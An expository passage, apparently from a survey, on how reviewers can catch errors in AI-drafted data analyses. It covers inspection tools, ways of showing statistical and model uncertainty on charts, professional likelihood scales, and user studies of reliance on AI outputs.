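*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows such a run as a timeline. Cards show each plan and its summary, and small symbols mark individual findings, which the analyst can open to see the code, plots and output behind them. Each data column is a line that passes through the analyses that used it, and its label grows with the column's involvement. The analyst can pause or stop a line of inquiry, or click a finding to ask for more detail.

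The column lines could help a reviewer notice an error like Alex's without opening any code. In an analysis of returned products, it would look odd if "Units ordered" was prominent and "Product" barely appeared. Liu and colleagues did not test this use.

The evaluation consisted of two case studies and a session with 12 students. In one case, a social media analyst wanted to know what determined an unexplained popularity score for tweets. The analyst stopped a plan to examine categorical and yes-or-no variables, pursued the numerical ones instead, and got a formula that explained about 95% of the variation in the score. The timeline made it easy to direct the agent, but it couldn't show whether the abandoned plan would have found something important. Nobody checked the formula against how the score was calculated.

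The students gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine of the 12 completed the set tasks without extra help, and 11 went back to earlier findings unprompted to inspect the columns or evidence behind them. That last figure is encouraging because it records behaviour. However, the study measured only whether people liked the system and could operate it. It planted no errors and had no comparison group, so it could not show whether AdaLens helped people find more mistakes.

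### Showing or restricting how a question becomes an analysis

AdaLens helps once an analysis is under way, but Alex's error occurred earlier, when the assistant interpreted "items". *Intent Graph* (Yang, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) displays that earlier stage. The system breaks a broad question into increasingly specific analysis tasks and draws them as a branching diagram that keeps the alternatives open. A second diagram links the ideas in the question to the columns that could measure them. The analyst can inspect and dispute each link, or go back and take another branch.

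In Alex's case, "items" might branch into units and products, each linked to a different column. Alex would see this choice before seeing any number, and so would not yet have a plausible answer of 5 to defend. But a model draws both diagrams, and if it leaves out the products meaning, the diagram will have one branch and look complete. Yang and colleagues give an example and a plan for a user study, so there is no evidence yet on how the system affects errors or what users think of it.

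Another approach limits what the model may do. *Assist, Don't Analyze* (Koonchanok, Kale and Reda, 2025) uses GPT-4 only to match a request to one of a fixed set of statistical tasks and translate it into a formula. For example, GPT-4 translates "Fit a linear model predicting flight price from flight duration" into *price ~ duration*, and established R packages then fit the model. If a request matches none of the tasks, the system prompts the user to enter a different request.

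This prevents invented results and faulty statistical code, and a one-line formula is much easier to check than a page of Python. It does not ensure correctness, although the designers say it does, because the model still chooses the formula. For example, a restricted system could translate "items" into a sum of units and calculate 5 without any arithmetic error. The only evaluation is an imagined example in which an airline analyst improves a pricing model step by step. The example shows how the system is meant to work, but it doesn't measure errors found or what real users think.

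### When a clear display increases trust

In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt an assumption behind all these tools, that people judge an answer better when they can see how it was produced. Their system, LinkQ, answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. The model writes a query, and LinkQ displays the query with an explanation, a diagram of the links it follows and a table of the entries it uses. Another diagram shows which stage the model has reached.

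The researchers watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ and deliberately included questions it tended to get wrong. They warned participants that it would make mistakes, demonstrated one, and put warning icons beside text the model had written. Participants often trusted wrong answers anyway, and some invented reasons why an odd answer might be right. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the 2023 Oscar for best picture, one participant wondered whether the sequel had won. When it wrongly found no security weaknesses linked to Google Chrome, another reasoned that a product with so much support probably had none.

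Participants liked the diagram of the model's progress more than any other feature, and Li and colleagues think it was probably the main cause of the misplaced trust. It showed the model searching, writing a query and summarizing the results, which the model also does when its answer is wrong. People who knew knowledge graphs well were more swayed by the diagram of the query. One looked at that diagram, decided the query was sound, and was certain of the answer before running it. People with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never inspected the query.

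The study can't establish that the displays caused the overreliance, because nobody used a version without them. A plain chat window might have led to even more unchecked answers. Three of the 14 participants had helped with the early design of LinkQ. Many participants did check answers. Seven followed links to the source entries, and five tested an answer against related facts, such as by looking up a film's full cast. Four accepted an answer without checking it.

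Even so, the result affects how to interpret praise for other tools. Four of the students who tried AdaLens said that seeing the process increased their trust, confidence or sense of control. That reaction was appropriate if the agent's work was good but would be overreliance if the work was wrong, and a usability score doesn't show which was the case.

The more promising displays give the reviewer something to compare. One LinkQ participant, asked about the film *Poseidon*, wanted to see all the entries with that name that the model had chosen from. Li and colleagues suggest showing contradictory or alternative interpretations. Seeing "5 units" beside "2 products" would make Alex choose, while a diagram with a tick beside "filter", "sum" and "draw chart" would only reassure. But Virk and Liu found that people had difficulty reasoning about alternatives even when they had them. Two concrete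 answers to the same question may be easier to weigh than two descriptions of a method, but that needs testing.

### Reviewing the returned-goods chart

The following procedure starts with the reviewer's own expectation, because the program manager mistakenly took theirs from the AI. The procedure is a judgement based on the errors people missed in these studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The draft is Alex's chart, which has one bar of height 5 labeled "Items returned, November" and a sentence that blames poor quality.

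1. **Write down what to count before reading the draft.** The company wants the number of distinct products bought in November that customers returned. If the reviewer doesn't know whether "items" means products, this is the time to ask.
2. **Compare the answer with a limit.** The table has three products, so 5 is impossible. This check works only because the table is tiny. The dataset in Gu and colleagues' study had 171 orders for 54 products, and an answer of 5 would have passed.
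3. **Open the rows behind the bar.** There are two, for product A with 2 units and product B with 3. The bar matches the sum of the units, but step 1 asked for products, and there are two of those. This check reveals the error however large the table is.
4. **Look at what the filters removed.** Here they removed only product C, which the buyer kept. In a larger table, the reviewer should list every value in the status column, in case some returns have a different label and drop out as the Nivea Men products did.
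5. **Recalculate from the original table.** The reviewer filters for November returns and counts distinct products without reusing the AI's code. The answer is 2.
6. **Correct the chart and its text.** The bar should have a height of 2 and the label "Distinct products returned". The sentence about quality has to go, since the table gives no reasons for the returns.
7. **Check the new version from the start.** A model asked to change the number may also change the filter or the axis. The reviewer then records the definition and the checks, so that the next person knows what the approval covers.

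Several reasonable checks would have passed the original chart:

| Check | What the reviewer finds | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for visible errors | One labeled bar on an axis that starts at zero | No |
| Run the code again | 5 | No |
| Compare the explanation with the code | Both add up the units in returned orders | No |
| Spot-check one order | Product A has 2 units and was returned | No |
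| Add up the returned units by hand | 2 + 3 = 5 | No |
| Compare the returned rows with the definition from step 1 | Two products, not five | Yes |

The first five checks test whether the assistant did what it said it did, and in this case it did. A reviewer with only a minute should do steps 1 and 3.

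## Ways of showing uncertainty on and beside charts

Doubt can remain about a chart even after careful review, and readers need to know what kind of doubt it is. Suppose a shop manager wants to know what share of last year's orders customers sent back. An AI assistant takes a random sample of 200 orders, finds 24 with the status "Returned" and draws a bar at 12%. The rate in the sample may differ from the rate for the full year, which is data uncertainty. The assistant may also have misread "Returned", because the shop's system gives the same status to parcels that the courier couldn't deliver. This second kind of doubt, model uncertainty, needs a different display.

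### Intervals and how people misread them

The usual display for data uncertainty is an interval, drawn as a line (an error bar) through the end of the bar. For a share p in a random sample of n, a common approximation to the 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 200, the square root is 0.023, so the interval is 12% plus or minus 4.5 points, or about 7.5% to 16.5%. Wilson's formula gives 8.2% to 17.2%.

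The 95% means that if the shop drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. A Bayesian credible interval can have the same ends, but it means that the true share has a 95% chance of lying inside it, given some starting assumption. Correll and Harrison (2025), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and an Atheist Walk Into an Error Bar*, point out that statisticians still argue about how to interpret these intervals, and that students, statisticians and even textbooks get them wrong. They also complain that scientific papers habitually omit the sample size or what the bars represent. Readers need to know what the bars represent because some charts draw one standard error on each side, which here would run from 9.7% to 14.3%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

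Two results can be statistically different even if their error bars overlap, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose a sample of 200 orders from the year before had 40 returns, or 20%, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 25.5%. The two bars overlap between 14.5% and 16.5%, but the difference is 8 points, and its 95% interval of about 0.9 to 15.1 points excludes zero. A chart that compares the years should show that difference with its own interval.

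Readers may also mistakenly expect the next sample to land inside the bar 95% of the time. A second sample of 200 orders from the same year would give a share outside the first interval about one time in six, because both samples vary. Others mistakenly treat every value inside the bar as equally plausible and every value outside it as ruled out. The bell curve behind the interval is about a seventh as high at the ends as in the middle, and it barely changes just beyond them.

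Sometimes an error bar is pointless. Correll and Harrison retell a story about a researcher who believed a disease did not exist in a certain population. The researcher found one case in a sample of 30 and asked which significance test to use, though that case had already disproved the belief.

### Shading, dots and animation

A density strip replaces the line with shading that is darkest at 12% and fades on both sides. This removes the abrupt cutoff at the ends of the line, but readers may not be able to tell where the shading ends or what a given shade means.

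A quantile dotplot divides the distribution into pieces with equal probability and draws a dot for each. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. In the shop's case, two of the 20 would lie above 15%, so a reader could count them and see a roughly 10% chance that the true share is that high. This treats the curve as a probability distribution for the true share, as a Bayesian analysis does. The chart needs a note on what a dot represents, or readers may think the shop checked 20 orders. Correll and Harrison describe a similar problem with grids of icons in weather forecasts, where one icon could stand for a run of the forecasting model, a part of the region or a day like the one in the forecast.

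A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one value drawn from the distribution, perhaps 12.9%, then 9.8%, then 14.1%. It is most useful for comparisons. If each frame showed a bar for each year, the year with 20% returns would have the taller bar in about 99 of 100 frames, and a viewer could see that without knowing how to interpret overlapping intervals. However, the animation doesn't work on paper, and the viewer has to watch it for a while.

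Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj (2025), in *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics*, get a still picture from the same idea. Their software draws the chart many times from resampled data and averages the images, so that places where the bar often ends look darker. The number of images sets the coverage. Take n values and one further draw from the same distribution. The further draw has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the highest of them all and the same chance of being the lowest, so the range of the first n values contains it with probability:

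1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With 39 images, this is 38/40, or 95%.

On a line chart, the same method produces a shaded band around the line, and the 95% applies to each point separately. If the errors in 12 monthly values were independent, the band would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of containing all 12 true values. A reader who applies the 95% to the whole line will be overconfident.

### Scores, highlights and written warnings

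None of these designs would look different if the assistant had misread "returned". The simplest way to show that it may have made such a mistake is a score for the whole answer, such as "80% confident" beside the chart. The score takes up little space and can help a reviewer decide which chart to open first. But it doesn't show which part of the answer is doubtful, and the reader now sees two percentages, 95% and 80%, that measure different things. If the score is calibrated, "about 80 of 100 past answers with this score were correct" is clearer, because it at least shows that the number refers to answers.

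Software can instead mark the doubtful step or word. On the shop's chart, the mark belongs beside the filter "status is Returned" in the record of how the assistant got its figure. In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) describe a tool that calculates several measures of uncertainty for every token a model processes. A designer could turn these measures into highlights. They suggest that high values can point to invented facts, but they did not test whether words with high values are more often wrong. Their main demonstration used a very small model on the opening of the US Declaration of Independence, where average entropy, one of the measures, rose from 1.70 to 6.33 when they reversed the word order.

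Ahmed and colleagues also caution that high entropy may reflect real ambiguity. One of their measures, varentropy, is supposed to be high when a model divides its probability between distinct alternatives. But it is exactly zero when the split is even between two words, such as "customer" and "courier", because both words are equally surprising. Highlights based on varentropy alone would therefore miss the clearest case of uncertainty between two alternatives.

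A verbal statement such as "I'm fairly sure" has the same weakness as an overall score and is vaguer. It is more useful to state the specific doubt, for example "This counts every order with the status 'Returned', including parcels the courier could not deliver." The manager can act on that without knowing how likely the mistake was. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* similarly recommends explaining what each source of uncertainty means for how people interpret and use the results. The software can write such a sentence only if it has detected the ambiguity.

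### Ranked lists of doubtful claims

An AI-drafted report may contain dozens of claims, and a reviewer can't check them all. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long AI-written answers. The participants marked everything from single dates to contradictions between sentences, and several wanted to be shown the passages that most needed checking before the rest.

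The resulting system highlights doubtful passages and lists them beside the text in order of priority. For most passages, the priority is one minus the estimated chance that the claim is supported, based on signals recorded while the model was writing. Clicking a passage opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search. On a report about the shop, an entry might read "'Returned' may include undelivered parcels" and suggest looking up the status codes.

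Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people, who each checked two AI-written texts on people, historical events or science before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one text and, for the other, labels showing whether each sentence had low, medium or high support. The same scoring model was behind both U-Lens and the labels. Each person could make up to five checks per text.

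| Average result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages with no error (out of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct verdicts | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (out of 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

The difference in correct verdicts was not statistically significant. People using U-Lens nearly always checked passages that contained an error, but they still reached the wrong verdict more than a quarter of the time. The list was much better at directing their attention to errors than at helping them judge what they found.

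The comparison doesn't show which feature helped, because U-Lens added finer highlights, a ranking and explanations at once. Mei and colleagues also left out texts that were nearly flawless, so a list for a mostly correct report would probably contain more false leads. U-Lens also needs signals from inside the model (here Qwen3-8B), so it can't be used with many commercial models.

Text without a highlight is a bigger worry. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and six said following its suggestions could fragment their reading and weaken their grasp of the whole. Mei and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained in the unmarked text. A ranked list that omits the definition of "returned" could make the manager less likely to question that definition.

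### Why one wider bar would be false precision

Suppose nine of the shop's 24 "returned" orders were parcels that the courier couldn't deliver. Customers then sent back 15 of the 200 orders, or 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 11.2%. The display could keep the two doubts apart like this:

| Part of the display | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Chart | A bar at 12% with a line from 7.5% to 16.5% |
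| Label for the line | "95% interval, random sample of 200 orders. Covers sampling error only." |
| Warning under the title | "Check what 'returned' means. This figure may include parcels the courier could not deliver." |
| Second result, if the software can calculate it | "Sent back by customers: 7.5% (3.8% to 11.2%)" |

Drawing a single bar from 3.8% to 16.5% instead would imply a probability that nobody has calculated, even though the bar looks more cautious. To call it a 95% range, the designer would need a complete list of the ways the model could have misread the request and a reliable probability for each. The model might also have missed returns recorded as exchanges, in which case the true figure could lie outside the wider bar.

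The central estimate of a merged bar is misleading too. If the model gives its own reading an 80% chance and the other reading 20%, the weighted average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 7.5, or 11.1%, which is not the estimate under either definition. More data make the problem worse. With 20,000 orders and the same shares, the two intervals would shrink to 11.5%–12.5% and 7.1%–7.9%. A merged bar would run from 7.1% to 12.5%, and most of it would cover values that are implausible under either definition. The analyst could resolve the ambiguity by asking the manager which definition to use, but not by collecting more orders.

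Sometimes it makes sense to combine the two. For example, someone who has to set a budget before the manager replies could weight the cost under each definition by its probability. Those weights are guesses, so they should be visible in the budget calculation instead of hidden in an error bar. Correll and Harrison make the related point that people's doubts about data are often qualitative and go beyond what one error bar can show.

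### Plots of alternative analyses

If the manager had asked only how many orders "came back", both definitions would be defensible, and the gap between 7.5% and 12% would be analytic-choice uncertainty. A specification plot shows this by giving every analysis its own dot, in order of result, with a grid underneath that records the choices behind it. The four analyses of the shop's October and November refunds, discussed earlier, would look like this:

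| Change in refunds | −17% | +4% | +33% | +100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average refund | ● | | ● | |
| Total refunded | | ● | | ● |
| $115 refund left out | ● | ● | | |
| $115 refund kept | | | ● | ● |

A full plot shows the top row as dots on a numerical scale, each with an interval for its own data uncertainty. The grid makes it easy to see that leaving out the large refund lowers the result for every measure.

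With hundreds of analyses, the dots form a smooth rising curve that readers can mistake for a probability distribution. Petek and colleagues' method of averaging images could overlay charts from different analyses, but it would have the same problem. The 95% guarantee would no longer hold, because analyses on a list are not random draws.

If one choice explains most of the spread, as it did for trading volume in Gao and Xiao's study, separate panels are better. A single range from −4.6% to 6.1% a year would hide that trading rose in dollars but fell in shares.

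### Keeping "nearly" when text becomes a chart

Software that turns text into charts can also drop uncertainty that the writer expressed. If a writer describes a research centre as covering "nearly 70,000 square meters", most of these systems draw a bar at exactly 70,000. *UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026) collected 211 such expressions from 12 documents, sorted them into four overlapping categories and designed marks for each.

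| Category | Example | Mark on a bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential derivation | 6,000 of 10,000 students study engineering, so 4,000 do not | Diagonal hatching, with a question mark that opens the calculation |
| Precision boundaries | "Approximately 15%", "between 4% and 5%", "more than 8%" | A wavy top, a bracketed range or a gradient |
| Surface form normalization | "2.5M" beside "2,500,000" | A thick border, with the original wording on request |
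| Non-inferable gaps | "Significant improvement", with no figures | The label "N/A" where the bar would be |

The researchers explained the marks to 12 participants, then gave them matching tasks with four options each. Participants picked the right text for a chart 85% of the time and the right chart for a text 76% of the time. People can therefore use the marks soon after learning them, but a reader who sees a wavy bar in a report with no explanation might do worse.

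Participants did badly on the two questions that asked them to choose a line chart for a text, with 50% and 42% choosing correctly. (Zhang and colleagues give an average of 53% for line charts, but that includes a third question that their results table lists as a bar chart.) For a text about a rate that had stayed below 6.5% for ten years, participants rejected a flat line at that level because they expected the values to vary. When the task was to choose a text for a chart, all 12 matched one of the line charts correctly, so some of the marks were readable even though people didn't expect them. The researchers conclude that line charts need a new design, possibly with bands or interval markers.

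Eight of the 12 participants either found the gradients confusing or did not notice them. One participant asked whether the fading showed a probability density, which suggests that density strips without a scale may also confuse readers. All 12 disliked "N/A", which some took for a zero or a software error. The wavy edges did better, and 11 of the 12 valued the pop-up explanations.

The gradients can also show a range the writer didn't intend, which the matching tasks didn't test. The system extends a bar by 3% for "slightly higher", 5% for "higher" and 8% for "much higher", but a writer who says "more than 8%" has given no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues considered having a model estimate a distribution for phrases such as "approximately 15%", but dropped the idea because nobody could verify that the distribution matched what the writer meant. The same objection applies to their fixed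 lengths.

In a second test, participants answered 83% of questions correctly after reading documents with these charts and 75% after reading plain text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers picked out the uncertain phrases by hand before GPT-4 classified them, so the study doesn't show that software can find those phrases on its own.

### Likelihood and confidence in professional reports

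Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, and some professions define them. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). It has seven bands:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
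| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood, which is the chance that an event will happen. Confidence describes how strong the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Under the directive, analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

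Past failures help explain the rule. According to the US National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of several estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and a 2007 version of Directive 203 told analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

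An analyst at the shop could make the same separation. The analyst could write "The share of orders marked 'Returned' is very likely below 15%", since the probability estimated from the sample is about 90%. A second sentence could address whether that figure answers the question, by saying "We have low confidence in this as a measure of customer returns, because the status also covers undelivered parcels."

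A "high confidence" label beside an AI-drafted chart could refer to the model's confidence score or to an analyst's judgement of the evidence, so the label should specify which.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. In its 2010 guidance, it bases confidence on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement, with five levels from very low to very high, and tells authors not to treat these as probabilities. US intelligence analysts would call a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not" because it reserves "likely" for 66% and above. The IPCC also lets authors attach a confidence level and a likelihood to the same finding, whereas US analysts would have to put them in separate sentences. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, for example,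 found with "high confidence" that the world was "likely" to reach that level between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. A chart that uses these likelihood terms should show the percentages beside them.

Neither convention was designed for analyses written by a model. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how analysts should present intelligence that AI helped to produce. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues held interviews, focus groups and an exercise with senior officials between June 2023 and January 2024. The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly, but they generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. This suggests that a sentence on why returns rose needs a more prominent caveat than a count of the returns.

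Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for AI-related limitations and guidance on when a report should mention AI's involvement. They also propose layering technical information, with a main text that anyone can understand and details of the system's performance available on request. They did not test particular wordings or layouts. For the shop, the first layer could show the 12%, its interval and the one-line warning about "returned", and a click could open the 24 orders, the filter and the model's score.

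## What analysts do when they are shown uncertainty

A warning beside a chart is only useful if it changes what the reader does. The argument for displaying model uncertainty has four premises:

1. The signal separates right answers from wrong ones.
2. People notice the signal and understand it.
3. They check more where uncertainty is high.
4. Checking finds the error.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose 100 drafts are wrong and a score flags 60 of them. Reviewers notice and understand 45 of those flags, check 30 of the drafts and find the error in 18. Even with a perfect score that flagged all 100, the same reviewers would find only 30 errors.

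Researchers have mostly tested these premises on medical questions, logic puzzles and staffing forecasts. The participants were rarely analysts, and the results may not apply to AI-drafted charts.

### Lower trust and better judgement

A warning can make people reject more wrong drafts simply by making them reject more of everything. The figures in this table are invented:

| Display | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Difference |
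|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| One that halves all acceptance | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| One that helps people tell drafts apart | 76% | 30% | 46 points |

Both displays halve overreliance, but they differ in how many correct drafts reviewers accept, so they would look equally effective in a study that measured only overreliance. In an example where 90 of 100 drafts are correct, a reviewer with no display accepts 72 correct drafts and 6 wrong ones, so 7.7% of accepted drafts are wrong. If a display halves acceptance of both correct and wrong drafts, the reviewer accepts 36 correct drafts and 3 wrong ones. The error rate is still 7.7%, and the reviewer now rejects 54 correct drafts instead of 18. With the more selective display, 4.2% of accepted drafts are wrong.

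*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this with the quantity in the table's last column, which they call action discrimination:

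D = (share of correct outputs accepted) − (share of wrong outputs accepted)

Some studies instead report the share of all decisions in which a person followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. This share can rise without any improvement in judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, so someone who followed all its advice without reading it would have scored 75%. With one interface, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The share of appropriate decisions therefore rose from about 62% to 67%, while D rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 points.

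*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between following the AI too often or too rarely overall and failing to tell which cases to follow it in. A company could reduce the first problem by telling staff how accurate the tool usually is. To reduce the second, staff need information about the individual draft.

It also helps to record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. If a reviewer had already added up the returned units and got 5, accepting Alex's chart would be a mistake but wouldn't show reliance on the AI.

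### How well the signal marks wrong answers

Confidence scores vary widely in how well they rank answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

Most users see no score and have to judge from the wording, which is a much weaker guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that weren't asked to hedge did so in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% compared with 40%), but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56.

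In the same study, some questions didn't specify what they referred to, much as Alex's question didn't define "items". When models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, yet they hedged those wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. Only 27 of 471 answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes the equivalent failure in database work, where a model writes a valid query that answers a different question from the one asked and reports the result as confidently as a correct one.

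Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of a hedge matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one from 24 similar pieces. The model was right only 36% of the time. The researchers showed 210 people different versions of the model's messages and asked whether they would accept each pick.

| What participants saw | Correct picks accepted | Wrong picks accepted | D |
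|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong picks only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The hedges on wrong picks worked about as well as seeing the board, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide which picks to hedge, and no real system has those answers. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedged picks (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% expected from hedging at random.

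Both sets of hedges lowered participants' ratings of the model's apparent confidence, from 86 out of 100 with the description alone to about 57 to 59. But acceptance of correct picks also dropped, from 87% to 49%. Participants were worse at telling correct picks from incorrect ones than with the description alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

The plain description is the most practical option in the table. It cut acceptance of wrong picks by 21 points, barely reduced acceptance of correct ones and needed no confidence score. For Alex's chart, the equivalent would be the label "units in returned orders" instead of "items returned".

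### Whether people understand the display

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty displays on 16 hospital staff who would use them at work: 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four nurses. They used forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. The uncertainty was about future quantities, not about whether a model had answered the right question, but the study is a good test of whether professionals can read an interval.

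One version of the forecast showed a single line. Another added a shaded 95% interval, with a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A third also let people compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. The researchers asked participants to name particular days and gave each answer an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect answer and lower if any days are missed or wrongly named.

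Participants scored 0.94 to 0.96 in every version when naming the days that needed a change to the shift plan. With the shaded band, they scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain demand forecast, and 0.31 when asked which had the most uncertain absence forecast. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of looking at its width, even with the note available. Rollwagen and colleagues point out that people in some earlier studies understood prediction intervals without any explanation, so the problem may depend on the users and the chart.

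The band also lowered decision confidence, from an average of 5.00 out of 7 to 3.94. Adding the record of past forecasts brought it to 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either other average. The version with the record always came last, so practice may explain some of the increase.

A drop in confidence would be useful if it mainly affected people who were getting answers wrong. Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and performance, although a study of 16 people could miss a moderate one. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning spare staff for days when the absence forecast was very uncertain.

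People find words easier to interpret. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants' estimates were lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure", higher when it began "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it began "I am sure".

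With the models' ordinary explanations, however, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations left out. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two already matched. People's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When people changed the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right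 on 39% of those questions.

### Whether people check more

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded whether people checked an answer as well as whether they accepted it. They analysed results from 192 people in the United States who were recruited through an online platform and passed screening and attention checks. All had used language models and were somewhat familiar with data analysis, but none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were correct and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

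The researchers divided participants evenly among four conditions. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, drawn as a red bar. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning steps with a score for each, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. That might have been a good sign if people had mainly agreed more with correct answers, but agreement rose by almost the same amount for wrong ones:

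| Display | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | D | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Scores for steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

Neither accuracy nor the gap between correct and wrong answers differed significantly across the conditions, so the low D for a single score could be due to chance. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word shading offers local reassurance. Some participants used the red words as a guide to what to check, while others found them distracting.

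Scores for reasoning steps had a different effect. People clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Their agreement with the AI didn't change, but they reported relying on it more. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have replaced outside checks because people felt they could judge the answer from the diagram itself.

The size of the fall in link-clicking is uncertain because the paper also gives this group's rates as 11.8% for correct answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8%. The figures for web searches are consistent. People who saw scores for steps searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The group without a display showed no significant difference, so the scores may have helped people focus their searches on wrong answers. But people who saw the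 scores still accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no uncertainty.

The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and the step scores lowered it by 0.29 points. As in the hospital study, people became less confident but did not make better decisions.

These results apply more to the three displays tested than to level of detail in general, because each display used a different uncertainty measure and visual design. The researchers also did not calibrate the scores, and the model is now old. An analyst who can open the source table is more likely to find an error than a layperson searching the web about a rare disease.

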